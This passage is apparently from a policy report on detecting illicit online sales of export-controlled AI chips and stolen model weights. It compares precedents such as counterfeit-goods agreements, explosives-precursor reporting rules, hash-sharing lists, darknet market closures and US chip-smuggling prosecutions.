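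Before the agreement, eBay refused to remove an object unless experts could prove it was stolen or illicitly obtained. Under the agreement, the seller has to satisfy the experts instead. If the seller can't, the experts notify Scotland Yard's art squad and eBay stops the sale, Antiques Trade Gazette reports. This change is useful for any goods whose illegality is hard to see in a photograph. Under a similar agreement for chips, an expert who noticed an H100 server at an unusual price could ask where it came from without first proving it was smuggled.

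The early results were poor. ChannelX's *Treasure still found on eBay* (2006) quotes the museum as saying that the number of potential treasure finds had "not noticeably decreased" since monitoring began. Many sellers claimed to have bought the objects in good faith, and the law at that time required the finder, not later buyers, to report them. But a couple of months is too short a trial to condemn the scheme. The government still cited the memorandum in an answer that uses figures from 2014, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*. US export law, by contrast, binds every later owner of a chip, but a dealer's claim of good faith would be just as hard to test.

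### Police ask for proof of origin

INTERPOL's expert group on stolen art first discussed internet sales at a meeting in Lyon in March 2006. According to UNESCO, the group recommended that INTERPOL, UNESCO and the International Council of Museums write a list of measures for their members. The three organizations published *Basic actions concerning cultural objects being offered for sale over the Internet* in 2007.

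The document recommends that governments encourage sales sites to display a standard warning, which advises buyers to request evidence that the object has a lawful origin, left its country legally and belongs to the seller. It also recommends that governments keep statistics, appoint an authority to monitor sales, and ask sites to give the police information about suspicious offers. None of this is binding, and the warning relies on buyers to demand the documents, so someone who wants a vase despite suspecting that it was looted can ignore it.

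A marketplace can itself require sellers to document where their goods came from, as eBay's German site began to do for archaeological objects in July 2008. The rule's effectiveness depends on how well the site checks the documents. A moderator may notice a missing document but not a false one, and false documents have already appeared in the chip trade. Genuine documents can mislead too, since the customer who allegedly bought 7,000 chips from Lenovo under a false identity would have had a real Lenovo invoice to show.

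For chips, a marketplace could ask the server builder to confirm the invoice and serial numbers, but the answer would not show whether BIS would allow the next sale.

### Brand owners report fakes

A company whose trademark appears on a fake has a legal right and a commercial reason to get it removed. Brand owners and platforms cooperate on removals under the EU's memorandum of understanding on counterfeit goods, which they first agreed in 2011 and revised in 2016. The European Commission (2024) lists 16 brand owners, including Apple, Nike and Adidas, along with platforms such as Alibaba and Amazon. The memorandum had 34 signatories in April 2024, when the second-hand fashion site Vestiaire Collective joined, according to the European Commission's *Online counterfeit sales* (2024).

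Brand owners notify the platforms of suspected fakes. The platforms decide on those notices, take their own preventive measures and act against repeat offenders, and both sides promise to help the police and customs. According to the OECD, they were to meet every quarter in the first year after the memorandum was revised and assess progress against agreed indicators. That is more than the wildlife coalition has made public, although the parties still supply much of the data. The Commission evaluated the memorandum in 2020, and in 2024 the signatories agreed to modernise it. In April 2026 the Commission brought in the EU's Intellectual Property Office to help it enforce the Digital Services Act against counterfeits on the largest platforms.

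The large marketplaces also run their own programmes. eBay has taken reports from verified rights owners since the late 1990s. Amazon lets some approved brands remove listings themselves, and can withdraw that power from a brand that makes too many mistakes. It also offers manufacturers a unique code for every unit, which its warehouses scan before shipping. Amazon says it seized more than 15 million counterfeit items in 2024. Like the wildlife total, this figure is self-reported, and it could rise because Amazon searched harder or because more fakes arrived.

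A newer forum includes payment companies. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Temu inks MoU with IACC amid concerns over illegal goods* (2025) reports that Temu joined a council set up by the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade group, alongside Amazon, eBay, Mastercard, PayPal and Visa. A seller can open a new shop account in minutes but may struggle to replace a cancelled card-payment account. Losing that account would hurt people who sell single AI cards more than dealers in $1 million servers, whose customers are likely to pay by bank transfer.

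Nvidia could use these programmes against an old A100 relabelled as an H100, but it would have more trouble with a genuine B300 that had been smuggled, because trademark law usually lets the owner of a genuine product resell it. European law makes an exception for goods first sold outside the European Economic Area, but the EU memorandum excludes such disputes. Nvidia would therefore have to persuade marketplaces to accept reports of diversion as well as counterfeiting, and the marketplaces would have to decide how much evidence to ask for.

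### Marketplaces report suspicious buyers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) covers explosives precursors, chemicals such as strong hydrogen peroxide that have ordinary uses but can also be made into home-made bombs. Members of the public may not buy the more dangerous ones above a set concentration unless their country has a licensing system. Businesses and farmers may buy them if they can show a need. Before selling to a new business customer, the seller must ask for a representative's proof of identity, the company's registration details and the intended use, and keep this information for 18 months.

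Marketplaces have duties as well as sellers. The Commission had originally proposed to exempt those that acted only as intermediaries from having to detect suspicious transactions, as European Commission's *Online marketplaces* (2019) records, but the final law includes them. They must inform sellers of the rules, help ensure that sellers check their customers, and have procedures for spotting suspicious transactions. The regulation lists five warning signs in a buyer:

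- being unclear about the intended use
- being unfamiliar with that use, or unable to explain it plausibly
- ordering unusual quantities, combinations or concentrations
- refusing to prove identity, address or business status
- insisting on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash

Suppose a new customer orders 200 litres of concentrated hydrogen peroxide for a hair salon and refuses to give a company number. If the marketplace's staff conclude that the order is suspicious, they then have 24 hours to report it to a national contact point, often a police unit, which must be reachable day and night. The report includes the customer's identity, if known, and the reasons for suspicion. The marketplace may refuse the order but does not have to.

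The 24 hours start when the marketplace considers the order suspicious, not when the order is placed. Under this rule alone, a marketplace could avoid reporting by never checking its orders, so the separate duty to have detection procedures matters. Sellers and professional users must also report significant thefts and disappearances within 24 hours of discovering them.

It is not clear how many attacks these reports have prevented. The Commission was still evaluating the law in November 2025 (European Commission, *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives*, 2025). Business customers are one weak point. *Preparing Bomb Attacks by Exploiting Professional User Status* (Hübelbauer, 2026) discusses a 19-year-old arrested by Austrian police over a planned attack in August 2024, who had allegedly stolen chemicals from his former workplace. Checks on buyers cannot stop an employee from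 stealing chemicals after a legitimate sale.

Despite this, the precursors law is a closer model for chips than any of the voluntary schemes. Precursors, like chips, are lawful products whose danger depends on who buys them and why. The law's definition of a marketplace includes sites where businesses sell to other businesses, so it would cover the wholesale trade, which the Digital Services Act's rules on seller identity miss. Its duty to report disappearances would also partly make up for the lack of victims to complain. Smugglers would not report missing servers, but an honest landlord might do so if a tenant had emptied a server room.

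### Police search together for fake medicines

Since 2008, INTERPOL has coordinated Operation Pangea, in which police, customs and medicines regulators in many countries target illegal medicines at the same time. They inspect parcels, raid warehouses, and take down websites and social media pages. Supporting organizations include the Universal Postal Union, the World Health Organization and an institute that works with drug manufacturers.

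The latest operation ran from 10 to 23 March 2026 in 90 countries and territories. INTERPOL's *Global crackdown on illicit pharmaceuticals sees USD 15.5 million in seizures* (2026) reports 269 arrests, 6.42 million seized doses, and the disruption of about 5,700 websites, pages, channels and automated accounts. Earlier operations varied widely in length and size.

| Operation | Period | Arrests | Value seized | Sites, pages and other links closed or disrupted |
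|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangea XI | 9–16 October 2018 | 859 | $14 million | 3,671 |
| Pangea XVII | December 2024 to May 2025 | 769 | $65 million | about 13,000 |
| Pangea XVIII | 10–23 March 2026 | 269 | $15.5 million | about 5,700 |

The figures come from INTERPOL, including *Illicit online pharmaceuticals* for 2018 and *Record 769 arrests and USD 65 million in illicit pharmaceuticals seized* for the longer operation. The last two rows don't show whether the trade shrank or grew, because the earlier operation lasted about six months and the 2026 one lasted two weeks. The 2026 operation disrupted fewer links in total but more than five times as many per day. Police had time to prepare for it and may have saved up cases.

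Arrests and seizures are better evidence than closed links, because a trader can replace a website more easily than a warehouse of pills. A national regulator may also be unable to close a site. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Operation Pangea XVIII* quotes an official as saying that the agency is limited in what it can do about websites registered outside Denmark. A joint operation helps because a regulator in another country may have the power the Danish one lacks.

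China took part in the 2026 operation because it has its own reasons to fight fake medicines. It would probably not join a similar sweep for chips, so the sweep would have to concentrate on countries that are already investigating diversion, such as Malaysia and Singapore.

### Shared lists of forbidden files

Stolen weights are files, so the closest precedents are the systems that technology companies use against images of child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called a "perceptual hash". The program shrinks the picture, removes the colour and measures how brightness varies across it, so a resized or lightly edited copy gives nearly the same numbers. A site computes the hash of each upload and treats it as a match if it is close enough to a hash on a list of known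 images.

Organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain maintain lists of hashes of images that trained staff have confirmed as illegal. Member companies download the lists and check uploads against them without exchanging the pictures. US law does not generally require companies to search for such images, but they must report any they find to NCMEC, which passes the reports to the police.

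The centre received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a change that let companies bundle related reports. So even when the law requires companies to report, the number of reports can change for administrative reasons.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017 and built a similar list for terrorist material. A company that finds a video adds its hash, and every other member decides whether to remove copies. The judgements are harder than for child abuse images, because a clip that recruits for a terrorist group on one page may be part of a news report on another. Civil-liberties groups object that outsiders cannot inspect the list for mistakes. A wrong entry may lead several companies to delete the same lawful file.

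The attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 severely tested this system. The killer broadcast it live on Facebook. In the next 24 hours the company removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload, so up to 300,000, or one in five, were posted before Facebook removed them. People had cropped the video, filmed it from screens and changed it in other ways, and Facebook added more than 800 visibly different versions to the shared list.

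A laboratory could submit hashes of its weights before any theft, so that a hub blocked even the first upload of an exact copy. This would be a large advantage over NCMEC's list, which can include a picture only after someone has found it. If a laboratory had 20 private models and listed each in ten common storage formats, it would submit only 200 hashes. A fingerprint sampled from the weights would identify altered copies, as PhotoDNA does for pictures.

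### Designs for printable guns

Designs for 3D-printed guns are perhaps the closest comparison to model weights, because they are dangerous files that people can alter and still use. In May 2013 the Texan company Defense Distributed published plans for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The US State Department then told the company to take the plans down because putting them online might be an unlicensed export of weapons information. The company complied, but copies were already on The Pirate Bay, a torrent site.

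The case led to years of litigation over whether publishing such a file is protected speech. In 2018 the State Department agreed in a settlement to let the company publish, and a group of states sued to stop it. The government then moved most of these files to BIS's jurisdiction. Since 2020, anyone who wants to post certain gun designs on the open internet, in a form ready for a 3D printer or other automatic machine tool, has needed a BIS licence.

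BIS therefore already controls the posting of one kind of file, gun designs, although it has dropped its control on model weights. The rule gives the government clear legal grounds to act against a publisher it can identify. But it has not made the designs scarce. Enthusiasts, many of whom live outside the United States or don't use their real names, share designs for newer and more capable guns through chat groups, specialist sites and torrents.

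Design-sharing sites enforce their own rules. Thingiverse, one of the largest, bans weapon designs, and in 2025 it agreed to strengthen its automatic screening after Manhattan's district attorney asked it to. Screening is difficult because stretching a design by 1 per cent changes the file's hash without affecting how the printed object can be used. A program can compare shapes instead, but a designer can split a gun into parts, and a trigger on its own may look like a shelf bracket. The uploader can also give the file a harmless name.

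A leading model's weights are harder to share and use than a gun design, which is small enough to email and works on a cheap printer. An anonymous uploader has fewer places to put the weights, and fewer people can use a copy, so removing them from two or three large hubs would probably slow their spread more than removing a gun design does. But a smaller model, like the leaked LLaMA, would spread much more like the Liberator gun design.

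### What each party would have to do

A scheme to detect illicit sales of chips or model weights could build on some existing arrangements. In Project Guardian, BIS asks exporters of sensitive goods to watch for and report suspicious enquiries. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an agreement under which members share information about threats to their models. The table shows what copying each of the other schemes would involve.

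| Scheme to copy | Restricted chips | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife coalition and treasure monitoring | BIS explains the rules to an expert institute. Nvidia supplies part numbers. The marketplace gives the institute a named contact and questions sellers it flags | The laboratory or an independent examiner flags uploads. The hub gives them a named contact |
| Basic Actions on cultural objects | BIS says which papers a seller should have. Nvidia and server builders confirm serial numbers. The marketplace holds the listing until they reply | The hub asks the uploader which model the file derives from and under what licence. The laboratory confirms or denies it |
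| Counterfeit memorandum | Nvidia reports fakes and chips it believes diverted. The marketplace changes its terms to accept both kinds of report | The laboratory reports stolen files. The hub removes them and looks for copies |
| Explosives precursors law | The marketplace records buyers and reports suspicious orders within a day. Nvidia reports missing chips. BIS runs the contact point | The laboratory reports a theft. The hub reports suspected stolen uploads and keeps the account records |
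| Operation Pangea | BIS arranges simultaneous inspections with other governments. Nvidia identifies the hardware. Marketplaces supply records on lawful request | Police search forums and hubs together, with laboratories ready to test samples |
| Hash lists | BIS or Nvidia lists serial numbers of chips known to be diverted. Marketplaces check new listings against it | Laboratories submit hashes and fingerprints. Hubs check every upload |

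The precursors law seems the best model for chips. If marketplaces sent suspicious orders to BIS, the agency could compare them with its confidential licensing records without disclosing those records. The five warning signs would need little change. For example, a data-centre company that orders far more servers than its site has electricity for is suspicious for much the same reason as a hair salon that orders 200 litres of peroxide.

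The main danger is that BIS would receive more reports than it could read. Suppose that 20 marketplaces each sent five reports a week and that each took an officer two hours. The invented figures give:

20 × 5 × 52 × 2 = 10,400 hours a year

That is about six full-time staff, not counting warehouse visits. Fines for missed orders would probably increase the number of reports further. Applying the duty only to complete servers, or to orders above a certain number of chips, would keep the number of reports down, but smugglers would learn the limit.

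Chinese platforms are the largest gap. Alibaba and Baidu take part in the work against wildlife trafficking, and China itself restricts trade in endangered species, but the companies have no similar legal reason to report a B300 listing. Any chip scheme the American government could arrange would therefore cover eBay, the American hardware marketplaces and perhaps some sites in South-East Asia, but not the sites where researchers have found most of the offers. It might still catch a smuggler's agent buying chips outside China.

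This problem is smaller for weights, because stealing trade secrets is illegal in China as well as in the United States and Europe. A Chinese hub could cite Chinese law when removing a stolen American model, and a Chinese laboratory might want an American hub to do the same for its models. Hash-sharing is also cheap enough to set up before anyone has stolen a leading model. It would need a contact at each laboratory who could answer at any hour. Meta took three days to ask Hugging Face to remove LLaMA, and users speculated for about as long before Mistral confirmed where miqu had come from.

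The wildlife coalition's abandoned target suggests measuring what is already on offer before a cooperation scheme begins. For chips, an outside group could run the same search on the same sites every month and record how many sellers had live offers, how long each offer stayed up and what price the seller asked. If removals rose while those numbers stayed the same, the scheme would not be reducing supply.

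## Whether to remove an offer or investigate the seller

Once an offer is confirmed to be illicit, the marketplace can remove it immediately or leave it up while investigators identify the seller. Removing it stops new buyers from seeing it but also alerts the seller, who may then delete messages, empty a bank account and move the servers being sold. Waiting lets investigators trace where the servers came from, but some may reach a prohibited buyer in the meantime.

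### What investigators can do while an offer stays up

The most urgent step is to preserve the site's records. US law lets the government require a communications provider to keep a user's existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while the government seeks a court order to read them. A marketplace that carries private messages probably counts as such a provider. Once the site has saved the seller's messages, login addresses and payment details, taking down the advertisement no longer puts those records at risk, but the seller can still destroy evidence kept elsewhere, such as in a warehouse or on a phone.

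A test purchase can reveal much more. The investigator can ask for an invoice, serial numbers, or a video of the server running and displaying a number the investigator chose. If the seller asks for a deposit, the investigator learns which bank account the seller uses, and its records may lead to a supplier. If the seller delivers, Nvidia can compare the serial numbers stored in the hardware with its shipment records. Each step costs more than the last. Sellers in Shenzhen have quoted $3 million for one B300 server, which is about 5 per cent of the $55 million that BIS had for export enforcement in 2024, according to Grunewald and Fist.

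An undercover agent also has to pose as a buyer who would need an export licence, and make sure the seller knows this, because buying a server in Ohio to use in Ohio does not break export law. An agreement between one seller and an undercover agent is not a conspiracy under US law, because the agent does not intend to commit the crime, but prosecutors can charge the seller with an attempt. The seller may claim entrapment, meaning that the agent talked an unwilling person into the crime. An earlier advertisement offering delivery to Russia would badly weaken that defence, which is a good reason to save a copy before removing it.

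Journalists and researchers should usually stop before paying. Buying a chip that they know someone has smuggled could itself violate US export law.

### How the American cases began

Operation Gatekeeper is the US government's investigation of the network around Hao Global, the company that allegedly bought chips from Lenovo under a false identity. The company's owner, Alan Hsu, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025.

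Intercepting a shipment can warn the smuggler, as an early seizure in this case shows. In February 2025, BIS agents detained one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta. The Wire China reports that he then switched to a network of Chinese-run warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with the made-up brand name "Sandkyan".

BIS agents found that operation three months later. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) is a BIS agent's sworn statement against Fanyue Gong, who allegedly organised the relabelling. According to the statement, agents received information on 10 May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. The same day, they interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse, who told them about 14 pallets there and 26 more in transit, and supplied delivery orders and photographs. It is not clear who made the first contact.

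Two days later an undercover agent visited the warehouse and saw people changing the labels. Agents then secretly moved the chips to a government-controlled building, and the owners concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by another BIS agent, one of the alleged smugglers offered $1 million for the chips' return but wanted an inspection before paying. Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia data-centre company, allegedly helped send six inspectors, at least four of them his own employees. Agents watched the inspection on surveillance cameras, received the money in a government account, and openly detained the chips when the smugglers arrived with three trucks.

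Fox alleges that Yuan had joined the conspiracy by about 21 May, and the inspection took place about two weeks after the undercover visit. If BIS had announced a seizure on 12 May, it would have had the chips and the people relabelling them, but probably not the payment or the evidence of Yuan's part in the inspection. BIS lost little by waiting, because it already had the chips. Yuan and Gong have pleaded not guilty.

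Prosecutors allege that four people used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that sold no property, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes two completed exports totaling 400 A100s, and two more that law enforcement stopped, involving ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The department does not explain how the investigation started. According to Fortune's (2025) account of the indictment, the defendants found customers in China before placing their orders, so they had no obvious need to advertise.

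Agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company EarthMade Computer, on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) dates the purchases to 2023 and 2024 and reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. An FBI official thanked private companies for their help. Nvidia said that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, but it did not claim to have started this one. The arrest came about two years after most of the alleged sales, when the buyers had already got much of their use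 out of the chips.

The origin of a fourth case is better documented. Prosecutors allege that three people tried to order 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the names of Thai companies. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* traces the investigation to an anonymous email that BIS received in early 2024, with screenshots of the suspects' correspondence. The Daily Signal credits Nvidia and Supermicro with alerting law enforcement. Both accounts may be right, because the companies had their own suspicions. According to the US Department of Justice, the server seller found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails, and the chip maker could not verify the Thai customer.

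These accounts of how the investigations began include no online listings. Where the origin is known, the investigation began with information from people or companies close to the deal. This is evidence against relying on listings alone, but it does not prove that listings played no part. O'Neill states that his affidavit omits some of what he knows, and KEDT (2025) reports that many records in Hsu's case were still inaccessible when prosecutors announced the operation. Prosecutors can also most easily charge people in the United States, while researchers have found most listings on Chinese sites.

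If insiders start most cases, paying them may produce more leads than searching for advertisements, because a warehouse worker who has seen the pallets knows things that a photograph on Taobao cannot show. Grunewald and Fist propose rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose programme has helped it collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Senators from both parties introduced a bill for such a scheme in April 2025.

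### More leads than investigators

Leaving an offer up makes sense only if somebody will investigate it. When Grunewald and Fist wrote in June 2025, Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limited what BIS could investigate inside China, and one BIS officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia. As of May 2024, BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers. Grunewald and Fist estimate that chip smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much on smuggling as BIS could on enforcing the chip controls.

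In January 2026, Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent, from $191 million when Grunewald and Fist wrote to $235 million. The White House had requested $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year. But experienced staff had been leaving since the start of 2025, and new investigators need time to learn the work. The Wire China also cites a report that the administration had forced out two officials who worked on restricting technology sales to China.

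Chung (2025), a former intelligence officer, suggests in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that the intelligence agencies lend BIS about ten analysts. Chung argues that BIS mostly punishes violations after they happen, whereas these analysts could map shell companies and smuggling routes in advance. They might recognise a telephone number in a listing that meant nothing to the marketplace. Companies may share less with BIS if they expect intelligence agencies to read their reports, so Chung would keep compliance reports separate from intelligence work.

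An invented example shows why staffing matters so much to the choice. Suppose that a dealer sells 100 chips a month and that removing the advertisement would prevent only a fifth of those sales, because other customers already have the dealer's number. Leaving it up for three months would then allow 60 extra sales. If an investigation could stop a supplier who would otherwise divert 5,000 chips, waiting would be worthwhile at any chance of success above:

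60 ÷ 5,000 = 1.2%

Leaving an offer up can help an investigation only if someone opens one. A marketplace could therefore save the records, report the offer to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and remove it unless BIS asks for more time within a week.

Other governments can sometimes act where BIS cannot. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that nine people were facing charges in Taiwan in September 2026 over illegal exports of B300s to China. The most useful thing an investigator can learn about an advertisement in Shenzhen may be the name of a supplier in Taiwan, Malaysia or California.

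### What happened after police closed darknet markets

Researchers have measured the effects of market closures much better for illegal drugs than for chips. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* (Van Buskirk and colleagues, 2017) reports counts of seller names on 39 darknet markets between October 2013 and November 2015. The number of names fell by 627 after police closed several markets in November 2014 (Operation Onymous), and by 910 after the operators of Evolution, then the largest market, shut it and disappeared with their customers' money. After each drop, the number grew again at about its previous rate.

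*Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) found that prices did not rise after Operation Onymous either, although many dealers retired. This suggests that the remaining dealers could easily meet demand.

*Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy et al., 2020) used Bitcoin payments to follow buyers and sellers through 24 unexpected closures. Users quickly moved to surviving markets, usually the one with the most trade. Those who moved had been more active than those who gave up, so a closure mainly removed the less committed users.

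In 2017, American and Dutch police took advantage of this migration. The Dutch secretly took control of the market Hansa on 20 June. When the Americans shut AlphaBay, the largest market, in early July, its users did not know why it had disappeared, and new registrations at Hansa rose eightfold. Dutch officers ran Hansa until 20 July, reading messages and collecting about 10,000 addresses of buyers outside the Netherlands. Drug sales continued, but the officers banned fentanyl, which is especially dangerous.

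Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, then looked for the two markets' sellers on Dream Market, a surviving competitor. Sellers who had left Hansa were more likely to take new names or encryption keys, which meant giving up the reputations they had built. So the secret takeover seems to have hurt them more than an ordinary closure would have.

Chip resellers who trade openly would probably recover from a removal even faster than drug dealers. A darknet seller depends on the market for customers, reviews and payment, while a dealer in Huaqiangbei has a shop, a telephone and regular suppliers. Taking over a market to unmask its sellers would achieve little when companies such as Runli advertise under their own names. It would also frighten a chip seller in Shenzhen less than a drug dealer if the sale is legal there and the police are not looking for him, although a chip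 dealer in Singapore or California has more to fear.

But chips are harder to replace than drugs. Nearly all of them come from Nvidia, which can trace each one to its first buyer. Closing a drug market leaves its suppliers in business, but a diverted server's serial number can lead investigators to a supplier, which Nvidia and the server builders can then stop supplying. The darknet studies are therefore useful for predicting what happens when a platform removes listings, but they are a poor guide to the effects of stopping a chip supplier.

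### Whether prices show that enforcement works

If enforcement makes smuggled chips scarce, their price should rise, as it did in 2026. By April, a month after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, a B300 server cost about $1 million in China. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, summarising the Financial Times, later put the price above 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), double the price six months earlier. The price of servers with the A100, a chip from 2020, had risen from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000.

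Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. At the time of the Financial Times report, a B300 server cost almost three times as much in China as in the United States, where it cost nearly $400,000. Sellers in Shenzhen have since quoted five to six times the American price, though buyers may not have paid that much.

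Several other causes could also have raised prices, and they would affect the number of chips sold differently.

| Cause | Price in China | Price in the United States | Smuggled chips sold in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police catch or deter more smugglers | Rises | Changes little | Fall |
| Chinese companies want more computing power | Rises | Changes little | Rise |
| Beijing keeps out licensed H200s | Rises | Changes little | Rise |
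| Memory becomes more expensive worldwide | Rises | Rises | Probably fall a little |

The price of a B300 server in China rose by at least 4 million yuan, or roughly $550,000, in six months, which is more than the entire server cost in the United States. Memory prices also rose, but they cannot explain most of the increase.

Beijing's refusal to admit licensed H200s is a more plausible cause, because buyers who had expected legal chips had to look elsewhere. But China had not been receiving licensed H200s before, so the refusal probably worsened an existing shortage.

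Renting AI chips used to be cheaper in China than in the United States but now costs as much or more, according to the Financial Times. Either fewer smuggled chips or stronger demand could have caused that. Growing Chinese demand is the hardest explanation to rule out. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, describes dozens of data centres under construction in western China, with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors.

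The A100's price is weaker evidence about smuggling, because many of the servers now on sale may predate the 2022 controls. But six-year-old computers normally lose value, so buyers' willingness to pay triple for these suggests that better chips have become hard to get.

Enforcement probably contributed to these prices, but the Supermicro prosecution was only part of it. Washington had already tightened enforcement in late 2025, and traders also blamed investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia for closing their routes. To separate the effect of enforcement from that of demand, researchers would need to know whether fewer chips were reaching China, and nobody has a reliable count. Higher prices also make smuggling more tempting. Someone who bought a B300 server for $400,000 and sold it for $1.1 million would make $700,000 before expenses.

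### Why weights cannot wait

Delay costs much more with stolen weights than with chips, because every download may become the source of many more copies. Suppose that people download a leaked model from a hub 50 times a day and that each of them independently has a 1 per cent chance of posting it somewhere else. The chance that at least one does so is:

after an hour (2 downloads): 1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2%

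after a day (50 downloads): 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39%

after a week (350 downloads): 1 − 0.99<sup>350</sup> ≈ 97%

These figures are also invented, and a famous model would spread much faster. A marketplace might reasonably give BIS a week to answer a report about chips, but a week would be far too long for stolen weights.

A hub loses little evidence by acting at once, because it already has the file, the uploader's account details and a log of who downloaded it. It can preserve all of these and block further downloads within minutes. It could also leave the page up and make downloads fail as if there were a technical fault, which might give investigators a few hours before the uploader became suspicious.

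If a seller on a criminal forum has not yet released the stolen weights, removing the advertisement would leave the weights in the seller's hands, and the seller could advertise on another forum or publish them out of spite. Police or the laboratory may do better to pose as a buyer and ask for a sample, which could show whether the weights are genuine and, if the laboratory marked its copies, which one leaked. They would have to work quickly, because another buyer might pay first. Buying the weights would not solve the problem either, because the seller could not prove that every other copy had been deleted.
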